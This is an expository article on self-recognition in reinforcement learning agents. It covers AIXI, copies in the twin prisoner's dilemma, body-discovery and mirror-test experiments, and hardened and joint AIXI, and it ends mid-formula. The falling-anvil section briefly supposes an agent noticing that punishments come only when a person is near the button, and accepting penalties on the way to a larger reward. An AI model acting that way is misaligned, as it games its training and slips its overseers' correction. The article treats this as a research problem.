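# Whether reinforcement learning agents can recognise themselves, their copies and their symmetric counterparts

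## What it means for a learning agent to recognise itself

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents that act, receive rewards, and adjust their behaviour to collect more reward. The agent may be a program that plays chess, a controller for a robot arm, or a language model that works through a task on a computer. The usual treatment separates the agent from its environment, which is everything else. Many real agents fit that split badly because they are also objects in the world. A robot's camera can film the robot's own arm. A company can run thousands of instances of one language model, and two of them may negotiate with each other.

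A learning agent recognises itself when it has correct beliefs about things such as which part of the world it controls, which other systems run its program, and which other agents are in a position symmetric to its own. The term does not imply that the agent is conscious. It also leaves open what the agent does with these beliefs, which is much of what makes the subject difficult.

### The agent, the environment and the mixture

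At each step $t$ the agent emits an action $a_t$ and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, made up of an observation $o_t$ and a numerical reward $r_t$. For a chess program, the action is a move, the observation is the opponent's reply, and the reward stays at zero until somebody wins. The history $h_{<t}$ is the record so far, $a_1e_1\ldots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$. A policy $\pi$ maps each history to the next action, or to probabilities over actions. An environment $\nu$ maps a history and an action to probabilities over the next percept. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) draws the agent and environment as two separate computers joined by two tapes. Each computer reads what the other writes and has a work tape that the other cannot access. So the environment receives the agent's actions but has no access to the program that produces them.

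The agent's aim is a high value, the expected sum of future rewards with later rewards counting for less. In the form that Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, use, the value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ is

$$V_{\nu}^{\pi}(h_{<t}) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t} r_k \,\middle|\, h_{<t}\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of the same reward now. (The factor $1-\gamma$ is bookkeeping: if rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does the value.)

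An agent that knew $\nu$ would only have to search for the best policy. A Bayesian agent, which does not know it, keeps a list of candidate environments with a weight $w(\nu)$ on each, and predicts with the weighted mixture

$$\xi(e_t \mid h_{<t}, a_t) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\,\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}, a_t).$$

After every percept, the agent raises the weight of the candidate environments that made the percept likely and lowers the weight of the rest. Suppose it starts by giving two environments equal weight, and its first percept has probability 0.9 under one and 0.3 under the other. The weights move from 0.5 each to 0.75 and 0.25. The agent then plans as though the weighted mixture were the true environment.

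Under this rule, the weights change only in response to percepts. The formula treats the agent's own action as given, so an agent that has just cooperated learns nothing from the fact that it cooperated.

### AIXI and the simplicity prior

This recipe needs a list of environments and a set of starting weights. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, takes every computable environment and gives the simple ones more weight. Its simplest version, as Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes it, fits on one line:

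$$a_t := \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_t r_t}\ldots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_t+\ldots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Each $q$ is a program that simulates some environment, and $U$ is a universal computer that runs $q$ on a sequence of actions and outputs percepts. The last sum is over every program whose output agrees with the history so far and with one possible continuation. The bracket adds up the rewards in that continuation, from the present step to the final step $m$ (this version uses a fixed lifetime instead of a discount factor). AIXI plans using the alternating sums and maxima, averaging over possible future percepts and assuming that it will pick the best action at each later step.

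The term $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is the simplicity prior, where $\ell(q)$ is the length of the program in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, as if each bit had been chosen by a coin toss. A 30-bit program therefore starts with 1/1024 of the weight of a 20-bit one, but evidence can make up the difference, such as ten percepts in a row that are each twice as probable under the longer program. For probabilistic environments the usual form is $w(\nu) = 2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$, the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that computes $\nu$. These lengths depend on the choice of $U$, but changing $U$ alters them by at most a constant, the length of an interpreter that translates from one machine to another. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *From AGI to ASI* that the constant may matter in practice.

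These weights also define the sense in which AIXI is optimal. No other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights, although another agent may well do better in a particular environment. No computer can run AIXI exactly, which makes it impractical as an engineering target. But it is a good test case for self-recognition, because a shortage of computing power cannot explain its failures to recognise something. Because AIXI is uncomputable, it also does not occur in any of its own hypotheses.

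### Three things to recognise

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes agents like AIXI as dualistic. A dualistic agent is separate from its environment and interacts with it only through actions and percepts, much as a person plays a video game through a controller and a screen. An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about. It is smaller than that world, is made of the same stuff, and may exist there in more than one copy. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that dualism is harmless in chess or Go but causes problems when other agents run the same source code, because each agent then encounters "echoes" of its own decision making.

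Hutter suggested in 2012 that self-awareness, in a technical sense, might only require that an agent "has and exploits" a model of itself, including its own algorithm. He left open whether AIXI qualifies. Having such a model is different from exploiting it, and having one covers at least three beliefs, none of which implies another.

The most modest form of self-recognition is a belief about what the agent controls. Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with AIXI as its brain. Its actions drive a loudspeaker and the motors in its limbs, its observations come from a camera and a microphone, and its reward depends partly on its battery and the condition of its body. A few of the things moving in the camera image move because of the command the robot has just sent. If the robot identifies these correctly, it puts high weight on environments in which its arm follows the motor commands and a passing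 dog does not. It can then plan with the arm, protect it from damage, and stop treating its own shadow as another creature. A dualistic agent can do all this, since "the arm moves when I send this signal" is an ordinary hypothesis about an environment. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent which has to check its own integrity, or upgrade itself, also needs a reliable model of how it functions.

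A copy is another running instance of the same program. An agent recognises a copy when it correctly believes that the other system maps histories to actions by the same policy as its own, wherever that system is and whatever it looks like. Two instances of a deterministic program with identical histories must take the same action. If one of them receives an extra observation, their actions may differ, although they still share a policy. If the program randomises, copies with identical histories have the same action probabilities but may still take different actions.

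An agent that knows another agent is its copy can predict what the copy will do in a situation where it has never observed it, by working out what it would do itself with the copy's history. Meulemans and colleagues state the principle as "similar agents behave similarly in similar situations", and they extend it from exact copies to functional similarity, meaning any shared structure between two policies that makes one informative about the other. In their account, functional similarity commonly arises when agents share an origin, like several AI systems built on one base model, or when they separately arrive at the same solution to the same task.

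A symmetry of a game is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, and an agent's symmetric counterpart is another agent whose position such a relabelling maps onto its own. Suppose two identical cars meet head-on in a narrow lane and one has to reverse. Swapping the drivers' names leaves the problem unchanged. A driver can recognise this from the game alone, without knowing how the other driver thinks, but can conclude less from it than from knowing that the other is a copy. If both reason well from the structure of the game alone, any argument for one to reverse is equally an argument for the other to reverse. So each driver can rule out a plan such as "driver A reverses" unless they already agree on which of them is A, and can look for something that tells them apart or toss a coin.

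Two agents can be copies without being symmetric counterparts, or symmetric counterparts without being copies. One program may play both the buyer and the seller in a negotiation, where no symmetry connects the two positions. Programs from two rival firms may meet in a perfectly symmetric game. Leslie (1991) describes a far stronger match, a double in the other half of the universe who cannot fail to do whatever Leslie does. To get a bird killed there, Leslie need only throw a stone appropriately here. He calls this "quasi-causing", since it is not true causation. The match is guaranteed because the other man is a real double, and a symmetric position in a game does not provide that guarantee.

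### Knowing that the opponent is a copy, and defecting anyway

In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players choose at the same moment, without contact, whether to cooperate or defect. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma the players are two copies of one agent and they play once. The agent's payoffs, here and throughout, are these (the game is symmetric, so the copy's follow by exchanging the roles):

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
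|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

Defection is the dominant strategy because it gives a higher payoff whatever the copy does: 5 rather than 3 if the copy cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if it defects. But two deterministic copies with the same history choose the same action, so they get either 3 each or 1 each. Even if they randomise independently, each cooperating with probability $p$, each has an expected payoff of $1 + 3p - p^2$, which is highest at $p = 1$.

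Suppose the agent has conclusive proof that the other player is its copy, with the same history. It has fully recognised its copy, but it may still defect without being mistaken about any fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the reasoning for two players who know they think alike. One player's cooperation is good evidence that the other cooperates but does not cause it, and each is better off defecting whatever the other does. Demski and Garrabrant ask whether one of two robots with the same code and the same experiences should act as though its decision controls both.

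Philosophers have two main rules for such choices, and Everitt and colleagues write them in a form that isolates the disagreement. Let $s$ be a hidden state, something the agent can neither see nor influence when it acts, and let $u(e)$ be the utility of percept $e$. Evidential decision theory values an action by what one should expect on learning that one has taken it:

$$\sum_{e} u(e)\sum_{s} P(e \mid s,a)\,P(s \mid a).$$

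Causal decision theory values an action by what it would bring about, holding fixed what it does not cause:

$$\sum_{e} u(e)\sum_{s} P(e \mid s,a)\,P(s).$$

The formulas differ only in that an evidential agent updates its estimate of the hidden state based on the action it is considering, while a causal agent does not.

In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the hidden state is the copy's choice. Suppose the copy matches the agent's action with probability $r$, whichever action the agent takes. An evidential agent values cooperation at $3r$ and defection at $r + 5(1-r) = 5 - 4r$, so it cooperates when $r$ is above 5/7, or about 0.71. If the copy is certain to match, cooperation is worth 3 and defection is worth 1. A causal agent assigns a fixed probability $q$ to the copy cooperating. It values cooperation at $3q$ and defection at $5q + (1-q) = 1 + 4q$, which is larger by $1 + q$, so it defects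 for every $q$. The order of the four payoffs makes the game a dilemma, and their sizes set the evidential agent's threshold. With the payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 that Meulemans and colleagues use, the threshold rises to 3/4.

The best-known case of this disagreement is Newcomb's problem, which involves no twin. *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) brought it to philosophers' attention. An agent may take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box that holds \$1,000. A very reliable predictor has already forecast the agent's choice. The opaque box holds \$1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take it alone, and nothing if the predictor expected the agent to take both.

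If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an evidential agent expects \$990,000 from the opaque box alone and \$11,000 from both, so it takes only the opaque box, as it would for any accuracy above 50.05%. A causal agent takes both, reasoning that the million is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and that taking both yields \$1,000 more in either case. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis, a two-boxer himself, describes one-boxers as seeing a choice between a million dollars and a thousand. Two-boxers think the player has no choice about the million.

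In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the copy's choice plays the same role for each player as the prediction does in Newcomb's problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this observation to Allan Gibbard and William Harper (1978) and to David Lewis (1979). The two cases are nearly the same for software, because a predictor may have access to an AI's source code, as Everitt and colleagues note, and one obvious way to predict a program is to run a copy of it.

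Behaviour is a poor guide to whether an agent recognises its copy. A causal agent and an evidential agent can share all their beliefs, including the full joint distribution over hidden states, actions and percepts. Both can be certain that the opponent is a copy and agree on how likely it is to cooperate given that the agent cooperates, yet the causal agent defects and the evidential agent cooperates. An agent that defects may therefore know that it faces a copy, while one that cooperates may be running a program that cooperates with everybody, or may have an environment model that contains no copy and in which cooperating yields a reward of 3 and defecting a reward of 1. If an agent changes its play when an experimenter replaces the copy with an otherwise similar stranger, that is some evidence that it can tell them apart. If it doesn't, it may still be able to tell them apart, because a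 causal agent would defect against both.

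## Finding which part of the environment the agent controls

A new player of a video game sees four identical squares. One follows the arrow keys and the other three move on their own. The player can't tell which is which by looking, but can press a key and watch. A learning agent in the same position can find out which square it controls, like the robot with its arm, by weighing hypotheses such as "square A is mine", which predicts that pressing "up" moves A up, whatever B, C and D do.

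### Four squares, one of which obeys

Suppose the controlled square always moves as commanded, while each of the others picks one of four directions at random at every step. The agent starts with a weight of 1/4 on each of the four hypotheses about which square is its body, and commands "up". Its body is certain to go up, and each of the other squares goes up with probability 1/4. Any square that moves in a different direction therefore cannot be the body. The squares that go up share the weight equally, because the result was equally probable under each of the remaining hypotheses.

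If A and C go up, each now has a weight of 1/2. The agent then commands "left". A goes left and C goes down, so the agent has identified A as the square it controls after two commands. A wandering square matches all $n$ commands by chance with probability $4^{-n}$, so after $n$ commands the agent has ruled out all three wandering squares with probability $(1-4^{-n})^3$.

| Moves | Chance of having ruled out all three | Average weight on the right square |
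|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The search takes 1.8 moves on average. An agent that remembered only its latest move would never get past the row for one move.

Control is rarely this exact. Suppose the body moves as commanded 90% of the time and otherwise moves in one of the other three directions at random. Each time a square moves as commanded, the odds that it is the body rather than a wanderer rise by a factor of 3.6 (0.9 divided by 0.25), and each time it doesn't, they fall by a factor of 7.5. The agent can no longer rule out a square permanently, and one wrong move cancels the evidence from about one and a half correct ones.

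If control jumps from A to B in the middle of the game, the agent with exact control fails. It has already given B a weight of zero, and A no longer moves as commanded, so none of its hypotheses fits. The agent can avoid this by assuming from the start that control has a 1% chance of passing to another square at each step. B then keeps a weight of about 0.003, and the new search takes roughly as long as the old one. With 90% control, the odds start at 297 to 1 against B. Each move on which B follows the command and A doesn't multiplies B's odds by 27, so two such moves put B ahead.

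The controlled square is easy to identify in this example because the others move at random. If one of them drifted steadily to the right, an agent that kept pressing "right" could not tell whether it controlled that square. In *Body Discovery of Embodied AI*, Sun, Tian and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by having the agent send its control signals in random order, with no signal on some steps, and record how every feature of every object changes. For each signal, the agent compares the average change with the average change when it sends no signal, then shuffles the labels many times to see how often chance alone produces so large a difference. Any object that passes this test counts as part of the body, whether it is a joint or one of a cluster of drones. The method assumes that a signal affects only the step on which the agent sends it.

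In a simulated robotic arm, the method found 98% of the parts that the agent controlled. But at the usual 5% significance level, only 26% of what it flagged belonged to the arm, because running so many separate tests produces false positives. Correcting for the number of tests raised that figure to 65%, and the method missed hardly any more of the arm.

### People and algorithms in self-finding games

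In *Self-orienting in human and machine learning*, De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues (2023) built several simple video games in which playing well required working out which of a set of candidates was one's own. The 124 people who played were nearly optimal at this. Well-known deep reinforcement learning algorithms, which train a neural network by trial and error and excel at much more complex games, were far from optimal. De Freitas and colleagues define self-orienting as representing one's body at a specific time and place and recognising that representation as oneself. They suggest that this ability lets people cope flexibly with new settings.

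An algorithm can master a hard game and fail at an easy one, probably because it stores what it learns in the network's weights. Training adjusts those weights slowly, over a great many games, but the square the agent controls may change from one round to the next. The network therefore has to identify the square within the round, from a record of its recent commands and their results. A network that receives only the current frame cannot beat chance, however long it trains, because a still picture of identical squares contains no information about which one the agent controls. The comparison also favours people somewhat, since adults already expect to control something on the screen when they play a video game.

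Newer agents are much better at learning within a round. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) describes a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) trained across many navigation tasks so that it can adapt to a new one from the experience in its input. It often went straight to the reward after a single exposure, and it did better than two standard Q-learning agents trained on the same experience. The agent's body was not hidden among decoys, so the experiment shows only that an agent can acquire the kind of fast learning it needs to find itself.

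The best evidence on current systems comes from *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a set of puzzle games designed to be new to every player. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and acts by pressing a handful of keys and, in some games, clicking on cells. There are no instructions. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) points out that the agent isn't told what the objects represent or how its inputs affect them. People could solve all the games, but in March 2026 the best frontier model scored 0.5% on a scale that heavily penalises wasted moves.

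By September results had changed greatly, with ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reporting a score of 62.7% for that model on the standard setup and 99.9% on one that preserves its reasoning from one request to the next. The model needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. Memory had also made a large difference to an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that it solved all six levels of one game when it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories, whereas no frontier model had got beyond the first level on the official setup.

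These games test self-finding only indirectly, because in some of them the player has no body on the screen and changes the colours of tiles by clicking. Still, a system that works out unfamiliar controls in fewer moves than most people should have little trouble finding which of four squares it controls. The 2023 result is best read as a finding about the algorithms of its time, and it no longer supports a general claim that learning machines can't find what they control.

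### High reward in a fixed game

Reinforcement learning researchers were interested in this problem well before these games. They called it contingency awareness, meaning the recognition that some aspects of what happens are under one's own control. *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses the Atari game Freeway as an example, where the player moves a chicken across a road full of cars. The agent controls only the chicken, so the chicken's location is useful to track when exploring. An agent can learn this without labels, for example by training a network to predict, from two successive frames, which action the agent has just taken. The cars don't help with this prediction, so the network learns to rely on the chicken.

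A high score in Freeway is nevertheless poor evidence that an agent has identified which object it controls. The chicken looks the same in every game, so a network can learn a rule such as "press up when there is a gap in the traffic next to the chicken shape". The rule works because pressing "up" moves the chicken, but the network can follow it without representing that fact. Similarly, suppose the red square is the agent's body throughout training. "Steer red to the goal" and "find out which square responds to the actions, then steer it to the goal" earn nearly the same reward. The first is quicker because it skips the search, so training by reward alone would, if anything, favour it.

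An experimenter can tell the two rules apart by changing which square responds to the keys. The agent that steers red to the goal will then fail, because its key presses no longer move the red square, while the agent that searches for the square it controls will recover. The four weights in the example above are enough for even the second agent to play well, though it's debatable whether they amount to a representation of itself.

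### Robots and language models in front of mirrors

In the classic mirror test, an experimenter secretly marks the face of an animal or infant, places the subject in front of a mirror and watches the reaction. *Robot in the mirror* (2020) adapts the test to a humanoid robot. Robots have managed one part of the task, connecting the reflection with their own body, through movement alone. *Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020) recounts one of the earliest attempts, in which a robot learned the characteristic delay between sending a motor command and seeing something move. The researchers behind that attempt suggested that the mirror test may measure only an ability to adapt to new kinds of visual feedback.

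*BrainCog* (2022) describes a later experiment similar to the one with the four squares. Three identical-looking robots moved their arms at random in front of one mirror. Each had learned how its arm angles correspond to the angles it sees, and it picked out its own image by comparing the motion it predicted with the motions it saw. The robot in *Robot self/other distinction* (2020) likewise accumulates evidence that its own actions produce what it sees, which the paper presents as sensorimotor learning that requires no self-consciousness. Designers built the robots in both studies for this purpose, so the results do not show whether a general-purpose model would make the same inference without being set up to do so.

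In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues (2026) tested eight vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. Each model controlled a simulated body whose colour it could see only in an unlabelled mirror, and had to walk to the cube of the same colour. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 90% of episodes. Without the mirror, it had no evidence of its colour, but it always named one and still chose the correct cube in 52% of episodes. When it had the mirror but was also given a false statement about its colour, its success rate fell to 14%.

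In one condition, the room contained up to six other agents, so the model had to work out which reflection responded to its own actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 71%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen 3.6 Plus reached 67%, and the other five models stayed below 40%. These scores probably overstate the models' ability, because the scored answer is a colour that other agents may share, so a model can choose the wrong reflection and still reach the right cube. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference between 67% here and 52% with no mirror is also smaller than the statistical uncertainty.

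*MirrorBench* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 models could steer a hand to a mark on their own body, which they could see in a mirror. People succeeded every time. The best model succeeded in half its attempts when the prompt mentioned the mirror and laid out the reasoning step by step, but no model succeeded when the prompt did not mention the mirror. Several models did worse than random movement because they kept steering towards the reflected body.

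Most of these models are well behind the ones that now do well on ARC-AGI-3. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five systems, including GPT-6 Astra, by having them control robots handling objects near mirrors. GPT-6 Astra's success rate fell from 65% without a mirror to 62.5% with one upright mirror and 47.5% on a mirrored tabletop. Rex-M1 Preview's fell from 67% to 4% on the same tabletop. Some robots reached for reflected objects. The tasks didn't require any robot to recognise itself, but the results suggest that reflections still cause trouble for a model that can work out the controls of an unfamiliar game.

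### When something else moves exactly as the agent does

All the movement-based methods rely on the decoys sometimes failing to do what the agent commands. Suppose square B makes the same move as A at every step. The agent soon rules out C and D, but A and B stay at 1/2 each, because every observation is equally probable under both hypotheses. An agent that also considers the hypothesis "both squares are mine" will come to prefer it. Even if that hypothesis starts with a weight of only 1%, it overtakes the others after three moves, because the matching moves are certain under it but coincidental under the others.

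If B is a reflection, this conclusion is partly right, because the agent's commands move the reflection by moving the agent's arm. There is no reason for a test for controlled objects to exclude it. But B might instead be the body of another instance of the same deterministic program, receiving the same percepts. In that case only the other instance moves B, and it would keep doing so if someone unplugged the agent, so the agent would have mistaken a perfect correlation for control.

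Randomising the commands, as Sun and colleagues do, normally prevents this kind of mistake because nothing else in the world shares the agent's random sequence, but a copy that starts its random number generator from the same seed does share it. If the two draw their random numbers independently, B will fail to match the agent's command on three moves out of four, and the agent will soon correctly conclude that it doesn't control B. It won't have learned whether B runs the same program. If the draws and percepts both stay identical, the agent cannot tell which of the two instances it is.

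## Why AIXI has no hypothesis that contains itself

An agent can find the square it controls without considering that it is a program running on a machine. AIXI cannot consider this possibility. Suppose an impossibly powerful computer ran AIXI inside a robot, and the robot found the computer's circuit diagrams. AIXI could use them to predict sensor readings, but none of its hypotheses would describe the computer as the thing that chooses its actions. Its hypotheses have the wrong form for that, and they also cannot contain AIXI, because it is too hard to compute.

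### Actions come from outside, and AIXI is too hard to compute

Each of AIXI's hypotheses is an environment, a program that receives actions and returns percepts. The program may describe the robot's arm, battery and processor in any detail, but it contains no rule for what the agent will do next. The planning formula instead assumes that AIXI will pick the best action at every later step. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes this as planning decisions rather than predicting them. A hypothesis that contained the agent would have to be a universe, a program that generates the agent's actions as well as its percepts.

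Changing the form of the hypotheses would not be enough, because no program can do what AIXI does. Suppose a program could compute the forecasts of a mixture that gives every computable environment some weight. A second program could then run the first and always output the bit to which the mixture gives the lower probability. Each of these bits has a probability of at most 1/2 under the mixture, so the first 21 have a joint probability of at most $2^{-21}$. But the second program is also a computable environment, and if its weight is $2^{-20}$, the joint probability must be at least $2^{-20}$. This is a contradiction, so the first program cannot exist. (If the weight is smaller, the contradiction takes more bits to appear.) AIXI plans with such a mixture, and Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, place AIXI at a higher level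 of incomputability than the environments in its mixture.

Adding computing power doesn't give AIXI a hypothesis that contains itself. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, explains that if the hypotheses can use an oracle, a device that answers questions no program can, the best predictor for them is again too hard to compute, even with the oracle's help. (Reflective oracles, which answer some questions at random, avoid this.) Limiting computing power doesn't help either. AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI, considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps. According to Bensinger, in *The Problem with AIXI*, AIXItl itself has a size of around $t \cdot 2^l$, far too large to be one of the programs it considers.

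An embedded AIXI's prior therefore gives zero probability to the process that generates its history, so it lacks what learning theorists call a grain of truth. The same is true if the world contains another AIXI. Bensinger argues that when two AIXIs meet, neither can fully understand the other or draw direct conclusions about its own computations from the other's.

AIXI may still play well against its copy without recognising it. Suppose the two play the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly with identical histories. The copy always makes the same move as AIXI, and "the opponent's move equals my move" is a very short program. Once AIXI has tried both actions, it should come to expect 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. It then treats the copy's move as something it controls, like the agent that took a synchronised square for its own body. If AIXI has only ever defected, however, it has no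 evidence against the equally simple hypothesis that the opponent always defects.

### What AIXI can believe about its own machine

Some of AIXI's hypotheses come close to describing it. In one, the world contains a machine that runs a computable approximation of AIXI, and the machine's camera feed matches AIXI's own observations. In another, somebody is about to rewire the machine, so that from step 1,000 the command "left arm" will move the right arm. In others, the world will soon stop responding to AIXI's actions and respond to the machine's output instead. These are all ordinary environments. In the last case, the environment's program stops reading its action input at some step and uses the output of a simulated machine.

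Critics and defenders of AIXI disagree about whether believing such a hypothesis would amount to identifying with the machine. In Bensinger's essay, written as a dialogue, the character who defends AIXI replies that its self-models are just part of its environment program. If the simplest explanation of its percepts includes a description of its hardware, AIXI will come to believe that description. Engineers could even attach a scanner that reports the state of its transistors. A more general defence is that if human learning is computable, AIXI can learn to predict anything in its percepts that a person could learn to predict from them. People don't have exact models of their own brains, so it seems unfair to demand one of AIXI.

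The critics' best reply is that, when AIXI plans using a simulation of the robot, the simulated processor receives the camera's signal but does not produce the command on the output wire. The planning formula inserts that command from outside the simulation. If a laser cut the simulated processor in half, the formula would still insert the best action, unless the hypothesis also contained a special rule for that event.

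Such rules add bits to a hypothesis, which lowers its prior probability. Suppose the hypothesis that the world will start to obey the machine is 40 bits longer than the same hypothesis without the switch. Both give the same forecasts until the switch happens, so no percept before then can improve the odds, which are about a trillion to one against. AIXI would need to take the switch seriously beforehand for the belief to be useful, because its actions no longer matter afterwards.

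The critics are right about AIXI as Hutter defined it. Predicting what a machine will do is different from regarding one's own future choices as that machine's output, and the formula only provides for the first. But the consequences are easy to exaggerate. Wyeth discusses a game by Nate Soares, one of the critics, in which an agent can take one prize from a box or crack it open and take all ten. Cracking the box requires a huge computation, and the box destroys the prizes if a thermometer detects that the agent is heating up. Soares argues that AIXI is not equipped for this game because it doesn't understand that hardware computes it. Wyeth thinks this is a poor example, because an approximation of AIXI that controls which computations its hardware runs will learn how they affect the temperature, just as it learns the effects of its other actions. If it has no such control, the game is an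 unfair test.

### The falling anvil

The best-known example of the practical problem is a robot that drops an anvil on its own head to see what will happen. AIXI may well predict that the camera image will disappear, but it still plans as if it will be there afterwards to choose the best action. Bensinger suggests that if AIXI has observed grit on its lens, it might even predict a clearer view without the camera.

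An obvious precaution is to lower the reward a little whenever the robot starts to lift the anvil. AIXI generalises extremely well, so lessons about a few deadly objects should carry over to others. Bensinger objects that AIXI would be learning what its trainers consider deadly, which may leave out exotic dangers. AIXI might also suspect that a large reward lies at the bottom of a cliff and decide that the small punishments on the way are worth it. And it would notice that punishments happen only when a person is near the button, which is hard to train away because it is true.

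Wyeth illustrates the problem with milder damage. In an example he credits to Samuel Alexander, a robot cleans up a nuclear disaster site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory, making it take actions it did not choose. Hutter's formula leaves open how AIXI should treat an action it would never have chosen. The natural extension accepts the action as part of the history and continues from there. Suppose AIXI chooses "left" ten times in a radioactive room, but the robot goes right three of those times. The history then contains three "right" actions, each followed by a move to the right, just as it would for an undamaged robot that had chosen "right". AIXI therefore learns nothing about the room and will go back in, expecting to carry out the actions it chooses.

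Wyeth and Hutter devised a variant, hardened AIXI, that disregards the recorded actions. At every step it works out from its percepts what it would have chosen at each earlier step, and it puts those choices in the history. The history now contains ten "left" actions, three of them followed by a move to the right. That is evidence about the room. Let $f$ be the process that corrupts the actions, $\mu$ the environment, and $\mu_f$ an environment with the corruption built into its rules. Then

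$$V_{\mu}^{\,f\circ\pi_{\text{hardened}}} = V_{\mu_f}^{\,\pi_{\text{AIXI}}}.$$

So when the world corrupts its actions, hardened AIXI receives exactly as much reward as ordinary AIXI would if the corruption were part of the environment's dynamics.

This lets engineers prepare the robot for the anvil by tampering harmlessly with its processor and letting it observe the results. Suppose the hypothesis "damage to this box changes what my commands do" starts 40 bits behind its rival, but makes the results of each episode of tampering four times as probable. Each episode then closes the gap by 2 bits, so twenty episodes are enough to close it. Hardened AIXI would then treat a crushed processor as permanent corruption and have good reason to leave the anvil alone.

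AIXI still does not represent its choices as products of the processor. The argument also depends on someone doing the tampering safely first. A version of the equation holds for any deterministic policy, but a real machine would run an approximation of AIXI whose choices change as it gets more computing power. After an upgrade, it would disagree with many of its earlier choices and might attribute these to corruption too.

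### One distribution over actions and percepts

Hardened AIXI still uses hypotheses that take actions as input. Joint AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter analyse, instead puts one universal distribution, $\xi_U$, over the whole history $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots$, so each hypothesis $\nu_i$ is a universe whose rules generate both the actions and the percepts. Researchers had usually assumed that this idea would fail, but nobody seems to have proved it.

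To plan, joint AIXI needs a forecast of the next percept given the action it is considering:

$$\xi_U(e_t \mid h_{<t}, a_t) = \sum_i w_i(h_{<t}, a_t)\,\nu_i(e_t \mid h_{<t}, a_t), \qquad w_i(h_{<t}, a_t) = \frac{w_i\,\nu_i(h_{<t}, a_t)}{\xi_U(h_{<t}, a_t)}.$$

A universe's weight now depends on how probable that universe made the agent's actions, including the one it is considering. In AIXI's mixture, only percepts could change the weights.

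Suppose two universes have equal weight. In the first, the agent and another machine each cooperate with probability 0.9. In the second, each cooperates with probability 0.3. Before the agent acts, the other machine's chance of cooperating is 0.6. If the agent considers cooperating, the first universe's weight rises to 0.75, and the other machine's chance of cooperating also rises to 0.75. If the agent considers defecting, that weight falls to 0.125 and that chance falls to 0.375. Joint AIXI can therefore learn about other machines from its own behaviour, which makes it a kind of evidential decision maker.

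Joint AIXI is still not computable, so none of its universes contains the rule that picks its actions. Solomonoff proved that the universal distribution's forecasts converge to the true probabilities when a computable process generates the entire sequence. That condition fails here because no computable process generates the actions, even if a computable environment generates the percepts. Wyeth and Hutter could find no useful guarantee about the actions, so they assumed the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them.

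*Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) considers binary sequences in which every even bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits are arbitrary. A child would soon learn to predict the even bits. Yet for some of these sequences, all of them incomputable, the probability that the universal distribution assigns to the correct even bit never converges to 1. If the odd bits are actions and the even bits are percepts, the sequence describes an environment that echoes each action back as a reward. An exact copy acting in lockstep with the agent echoes the agent's actions in the same way.

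So for some sequence of actions, joint AIXI never properly learns the echo, and the probability that its forecasts give to the whole run of percepts shrinks to zero. With AIXI, by contrast, if the echo environment starts with a weight of $2^{-20}$, the probability of the run never falls below $2^{-20}$, whatever the actions. AIXI can therefore give the correct percept a probability of 1/2 or less at most 20 times.

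The cause is a peculiarity of the universal distribution. Some programs print part of a sequence and then stop, or loop forever without printing anything more. The forecasts for 0 and 1 therefore add up to less than 1, and the missing part is the probability that the sequence ends. Normalising the distribution means dividing each forecast by the total:

$$\hat\xi_U(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{\xi_U(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{\sum_{x'}\xi_U(x' \mid x_{<t})}.$$

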